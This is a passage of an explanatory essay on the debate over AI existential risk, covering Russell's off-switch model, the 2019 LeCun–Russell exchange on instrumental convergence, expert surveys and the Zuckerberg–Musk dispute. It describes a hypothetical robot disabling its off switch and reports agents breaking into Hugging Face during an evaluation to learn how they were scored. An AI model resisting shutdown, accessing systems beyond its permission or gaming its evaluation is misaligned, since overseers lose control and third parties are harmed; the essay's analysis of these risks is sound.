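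The model also starts with a robot whose goal is already to benefit the human, and building one is a large part of the problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a different proposal, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, for an agent that has no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time and so would not need to be uncertain about its objective. Russell's model shows that self-preservation is avoidable in principle, which LeCun also believed. It also shows that avoiding it takes a deliberate design change, which Russell thought most of the AI field was not making.

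### The 2019 argument on Facebook

LeCun and Russell debated this in September 2019, after LeCun posted *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Facebook. The thread is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. "Instrumental convergence" is the claim that most objectives lead to the same few intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

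Russell described a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and a button lets the robot disable the human first. The robot's best plan always includes pressing the button, however small the chance of a shutdown, because pressing it carries no penalty in the model. LeCun replied that he understood this but thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

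He gave five reasons for confidence. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to stay switched on. Designers would include safeguard terms in any open-ended objective, and they would keep a way to add new terms when problems appeared. Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, as people are to viruses. A specialised machine built to neutralise a rogue one would win every time, given similar computing power. This last reason was the remedy from the 2016 post, without the tags.

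The argument about finished tasks does not apply to many of the most valuable objectives, such as running an investment fund, because they are never finished. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, understood Russell to be objecting that the defensive machines would carry weapons and might have misspecified objectives themselves. LeCun answered that the machines would be like police with authority only over other machines.

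Zador objected that Russell had built his conclusion into the model. He argued that attacking people would be risky in reality because they would retaliate. In terms of the earlier numbers, he was saying that the penalty for disabling the switch is usually well above 0.2. This is a good objection as long as people can retaliate effectively. Russell replied that he was only showing that the dangerous behaviour needed no built-in emotion.

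When the AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that did not share human values, Russell answered that people were doing so "all the time". His main example was social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought it was an ordinary case of noticing a bad effect and fixing it.

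Both were right about the case. It shows that capable engineers at a rich company can give a powerful system a bad objective without the stupidity LeCun described, and that people can correct the mistake when the system does not resist. A superintelligent system with a reason to prevent changes to its objective would be harder to correct.

LeCun also suggested that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems. He compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one program produces fakes and the discriminator learns to detect them. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased. A machine that enforces an objective can therefore have exploitable flaws. For example, if the discriminator stays fixed while the other program learns to satisfy it, that program ends up producing one kind of output.

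By the end, the disagreement was much narrower than in 2015. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed objective and that people must be able to update it. But he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to give a new objective. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. He warned that as systems gain power, their mistakes do more harm and leave people less time to react, which also answers Brooks's argument about gradual adjustment.

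Alex Turner, who was then trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, later criticised both sides for not arguing about probability. He thought they should have asked how likely it is, in a given environment and across a range of plausible objectives, that seeking power is the best plan, or that training produces a machine that seeks it. Russell's model shows that the behaviour is possible. Zador guessed that killing all humans would almost never be the best plan, but nobody in the thread estimated how likely a machine would be to seek power in one of the many less extreme ways.

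### Guardrails and recent evidence

LeCun has since said more about how he would build safe machines. His lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), describe systems that can plan and have common sense "yet are steerable and safe". In August 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts towards people (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea. According to The Decoder, he wanted machines designed so that they can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within guardrails such as subservience and empathy. He would add many simple rules, including one against swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

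This is consistent with LeCun's 2015 remark that designers could build in altruism. But it makes safety depend on getting the guardrails right, and the guardrails are objectives too. A rule about kitchen knives is fairly easy to specify, whereas "subservience" leaves open whom the machine should obey when people disagree and whether it may influence what they ask for. Steven Byrnes, in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that some of the built-in drives in LeCun's published design work directly against human control. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains, so he does not rely on such machines being impossible.

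In the 2019 thread he also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because systems learned in advance and then carried out their task without regard to the objective. That is no longer true of AI agents, which plan and act over many steps. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators were scoring them.

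The break-in is evidence against the claim that machines do harm only if someone designs them to be malevolent. Knowing how a test is scored helps an agent do well on it, so the agents seem to have been pursuing an instrumental goal. This happened at one of the most experienced AI companies. But the break-in is not evidence of a drive to survive or dominate, and the agents came nowhere near threatening humanity. LeCun could fairly call it the kind of engineering failure that people find and fix.

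In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR gave its best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that LeCun's guardrails would hold in a much more capable machine.

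## The claims that experts are not worried and that warnings do harm

Most people cannot judge whether LeCun or Russell was right about objectives and off switches, so they have reason to ask what AI researchers in general believe. Etzioni offered an answer, based on his own survey, in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (*MIT Technology Review*, 20 September 2016).

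### Etzioni's survey

In March 2016 AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for significant and sustained contributions to the field. It had one question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the fellows thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty of them (41%) replied, and 44 gave their names, among them Hinton and Brooks. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

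| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the fellows who answered "more than 25 years" with those who answered "never", and concluded that 92.5% put superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". In their reply that November, Dafoe and Russell combined "more than 25 years" with "10–25 years" instead, and pointed out that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable. "Inevitable" is a little strong, since the survey asked when fellows expected it, but both sums are correct. Both include the 54 fellows who answered "more than 25 years", which covers any date from the 2040s onward. One fellow commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never."

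Neither sum measures worry. A fellow who expected a catastrophic superintelligence in 2050 would have counted in favour of Etzioni's headline, and one who expected a harmless superintelligence in 2030 would have counted against it. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and was surprised to find it used as evidence that he saw no threat.

Dafoe and Russell mainly objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about danger. They added that a risk more than 25 years away is still a risk, and that by Etzioni's reasoning people should also ignore catastrophic climate change. As Russell argued against Ng, how early to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes. Bostrom's case also did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. He had written that the typical estimates in his own surveys gave too little weight to later dates.

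Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, began with an apology for printing an anonymous fellow's comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump. The fellow had also called Bostrom a "professional scare monger". Etzioni had apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted. Etzioni maintained that people should judge claims about AI risk by data and that his article had supplied some. He did not answer the objection that his data were about dates. By November 2019 the article had a milder headline, *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*. The survey does not support this headline any better than the earlier one.

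### The figures in the reply

Dafoe and Russell said that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked the right question. They wrote that he had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the details of the survey, which dates from 2012 and 2013. Only 29 of the 100 people surveyed replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. The figure of 15% or more covers both kinds of bad outcome, "on balance bad" and existential catastrophe. On average, the 29 gave the first a probability of 13% and the second 8%, a total of 21%, so the 8% average for existential catastrophe is compatible with a majority at 15% or more.

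Dafoe and Russell's claim that a majority gave 15% or more is plausible, since the average was 21%. The paper does not confirm it, because it prints only averages, and seven people at 87% with the other 22 at zero would also average 21%. The claim also makes the group sound more alarmed than it was. Most of the 21% was for outcomes short of catastrophe, and the group gave an average of 60% to good outcomes.

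Etzioni objected to these surveys because Bostrom relied on data collected in Greece. The Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence supplied only 26 of the 170 replies, and its members put the probability of catastrophe at just 6%. A better criticism is that 115 replies came from two groups of people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. Those groups put the probability at 18% and 24%, which raised the paper's headline estimate of about one in three for a bad or extremely bad outcome.

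### What researchers thought of Russell's argument

A much larger survey was already complete when Etzioni's article appeared, though its results came out only the next year. In May and June 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. Dafoe was one of the paper's authors. They showed some of the respondents an extract from Russell's argument and asked whether it pointed at an important problem:

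- 11% said it was not a real problem
- 19% said it was not an important one
- 31% called it moderately important
- 34% called it important
- 5% put it among the most important problems in the field

In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, 70% of respondents thought Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance. But 63% said working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, while 28% thought it equally valuable and about 8% more valuable. The typical machine learning researcher in 2016 therefore agreed with Russell that the problem mattered but leaned towards Ng's view on when to work on it.

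Etzioni's headline fits these answers poorly. Asked about the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Respondents thought good outcomes were much more likely, but few people would call a 5% chance of an outcome that bad no threat. Nearly half (48%) wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and about one in ten wanted less.

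Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers, then quoted sceptics who were. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in May 2015 with Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which listed a dozen eminent researchers who expected superintelligence fairly soon or thought it dangerous. Not all of them were worried. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, welcomed the idea of machines succeeding humanity. Alexander also argued that the sceptics and those who were worried disagreed less than their rhetoric suggested.

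Alexander found in the post that sceptics repeatedly made two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be foolish. Leading believers in the risk agreed with both. Both sides thought a few bright people should start preliminary work but nobody should panic. Alexander quoted LeCun as saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it".

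This describes LeCun well, but Ng less so, since he thought such work unproductive. Alexander also acknowledged one serious disagreement, over whether people could deal with the problem when it arose or whether machines might improve too fast for that. Half of the 2016 respondents thought the argument for such an "intelligence explosion" was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right.

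When the survey results came out, Alexander suggested on Slate Star Codex that researchers might be accepting an argument without acting on it, much as people agree that charity matters more than luxuries but keep buying luxuries. Researchers who shared Ng's view that early work achieves little would have given the same answers, so the survey results cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

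### How opinion changed

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys that repeated the questions in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778. On most of the questions, researchers' views had moved closer to Russell's.

| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Put Russell's problem in the top two categories of importance | 39% | 54% |
| Think it harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% |
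| Want more priority for safety research | 48% | 70% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |

Researchers became less hopeful and took the problem more seriously, but the last row shows that the median respondent did not think catastrophe any more likely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a separate survey from 2019, found a median of only 2%. Even in 2023, respondents did not generally think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems. And 55% said that people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, so the sceptics' irritation with the press was widely shared.

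All these surveys have low response rates, between 15% and 21% for the three by Grace's teams. There is also good reason to doubt that researchers can forecast their own field. In 2016 they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. The answer was 122 years when the question was about every occupation instead, though the two questions should have similar answers.

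They also expected it to take about 43 years for AI to routinely prove publishable theorems by itself. Ten years later, Levent Alpoge, an Anthropic employee, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had reached by guiding the company's model Claude (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Because he guided the model, this is not quite the milestone in the survey, but it suggests that AI is well ahead of the expected pace. The surveys are good evidence that concern was common among experts, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is.

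### Zuckerberg and Musk

Others objected to the warnings themselves. The best-known clash over them, between the executives Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, began in private. On 19 November 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto, along with LeCun, another Facebook AI researcher and two Facebook executives. They tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong about AI. According to LeCun, Musk told them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Metz (2018) revealed the dinner in the *New York Times* article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, and added that a few weeks after it Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

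On 15 July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". He wanted regulation before anything went wrong because he thought it would be too late afterwards. According to Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, Musk argued that shareholders of a company that slowed down alone would ask why its competitors were moving faster, so regulators had to tell every company to "pause and make sure this is safe". Some governors doubted that it was wise to regulate a technology still in development. Musk answered that government should first gain "insight" into current research, according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*.

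In a live broadcast eight days later, a viewer asked Zuckerberg about Musk's remarks. Zuckerberg said he did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called it "pretty irresponsible". He also said that people need to be careful about what they build and how others will use it (Lui, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*). On 25 July Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "His understanding of the subject is limited."

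Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg addressed the other's argument in his post. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning professor at the University of Washington, sided with Zuckerberg and complained that researchers had tried in vain to teach Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers". Hassabis thought both men's views were extreme.

Etzioni went further at a conference in Palm Springs in March 2018. He said that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the idea of starting to worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument". But the minority who took the problem seriously was too large to call a fringe. In survey results that Grace and colleagues had published ten months earlier, about 37% of the machine learning researchers they asked thought Russell's problem was at least as valuable to work on now as other problems in AI.

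### The benefits argument

Zuckerberg called the warnings irresponsible because he believed AI would save lives. He said in the broadcast that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against "safer cars that are not going to have accidents" and against better diagnosis for the sick. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* (2017) quoted him as not seeing how people could do that "in good conscience". Etzioni had similarly written in 2016 that gloomy predictions often ignore AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents.

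Dafoe and Russell called this argument "nonsense". They wrote that nuclear engineers who study how a power station might melt down are not failing to consider the benefits of cheap electricity, and that those benefits are no reason to stop preventing meltdowns.

The comparison is a good reply to Etzioni, because the people he criticized were mostly asking for research. It is a weaker reply to Zuckerberg, because Musk had asked regulators to make companies pause, and a pause delays AI's benefits as well as its dangers. If AI would save a million lives a year and warnings delayed it by one year, a million people would die who could have been saved. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000.

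How high that bar is depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of extinction is 5%, the delay needs to remove only one four-hundredth of it. If the chance is one in 10 million, as Ng told the Senate forum in 2023, no delay could be worth a million lives. The benefits argument is therefore sound for someone who already thinks the risk is tiny, but it is not evidence that the risk is tiny. A year's delay may also not lower the risk at all if nobody uses it to work on safety.

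Musk has used the benefits argument himself. On a Tesla earnings call in 2018, after two fatal crashes involving the company's self-driving technology, he criticised the news media for not focusing on the deaths such technology could prevent.

### The distraction argument

Ng made a different complaint, that talk of superintelligence distracts from lost jobs, and Russell's comparison with nuclear engineers does not address it. The comparison shows that a person can study a technology's dangers while valuing its benefits, but Ng was worried about limited public attention. A country could have excellent engineers working to prevent meltdowns and still neglect the coal miners who lose their jobs to nuclear power, especially if its newspapers write only about meltdowns.

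Musk's appearance before the governors gives Ng some support. When Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs, Musk said that robots would do everything better than people, then moved on to the risk to civilisation, which made the headlines. But warnings about extinction may also draw attention to AI in general, including its effects on work. Sandoval asked his question in a discussion with the most famous person warning about AI, and the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting had jobs on its programme.

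The distraction argument needs evidence that concern about one danger reduces concern about the other. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 different scenarios deserved. For each scenario, from biased hiring systems to powerful AI with the wrong goals, more than 30% of the researchers chose "substantial" or "extreme". False information ranked highest, at 86%. Researchers can evidently worry about several dangers at once, though this does not show that legislators and newspapers can. If attention is limited, the right share for each danger depends on how likely and how bad it is, so the distraction argument also depends on the size of the risk.

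### Commercial interests and Zuckerberg's later position

Zuckerberg and Musk both had money at stake. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, pointed out that Facebook needed AI to predict what its users wanted to read and watch, and that Tesla's cars could not improve without it. Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in calming fears that might lead to regulation. Musk's interests were more mixed. Rules for every company would have applied to Tesla too, and he generally disliked regulation. At the same meeting he asked governors to lift laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, according to AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017). But he had also helped found the AI laboratory OpenAI in 2015, and some critics thought his warnings were good for his brand.

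Zuckerberg's company, now called Meta, has since set out to build superintelligence. In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he expects people to be using it within the next few years. He grants that its challenges will probably be greater than any in living memory and that people should take them "very seriously", which is stronger than his general caution in 2017. But he is still surprised that AI developers talk so much about doom, and he asks why anyone who believed AI would eliminate most jobs would rush to build it.

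Zuckerberg emphasises the danger of concentrated power. Knapp (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*, quotes him as saying that it is "literally impossible" for a single benevolent superintelligence to be aligned with everyone at once. He proposes giving superintelligence to as many people as possible and relying on a balance of power. That would help against a company or government that wanted to rule everyone else. It would help less against a misspecified objective, because copies of a system with the same flaw would not balance one another.

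In September 2026 Zuckerberg rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown and said each company was responsible for the safety of its own technology (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He argued that competition would push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). Musk, by contrast, had told the governors in 2017 that competition pushes companies to hurry.

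Competition probably does both. Customers leave a company whose product harms them, which gives the company a strong incentive to fix faults they notice. They have less reason to leave when the product harms someone else, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they cannot punish a company for a mistake that kills everyone.

Alexandr Wang, Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, sounds closer to Musk. On 22 November 2026 he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better successors, or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Giella reported that Wang also criticised the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable, and urged it to leave its "default path".
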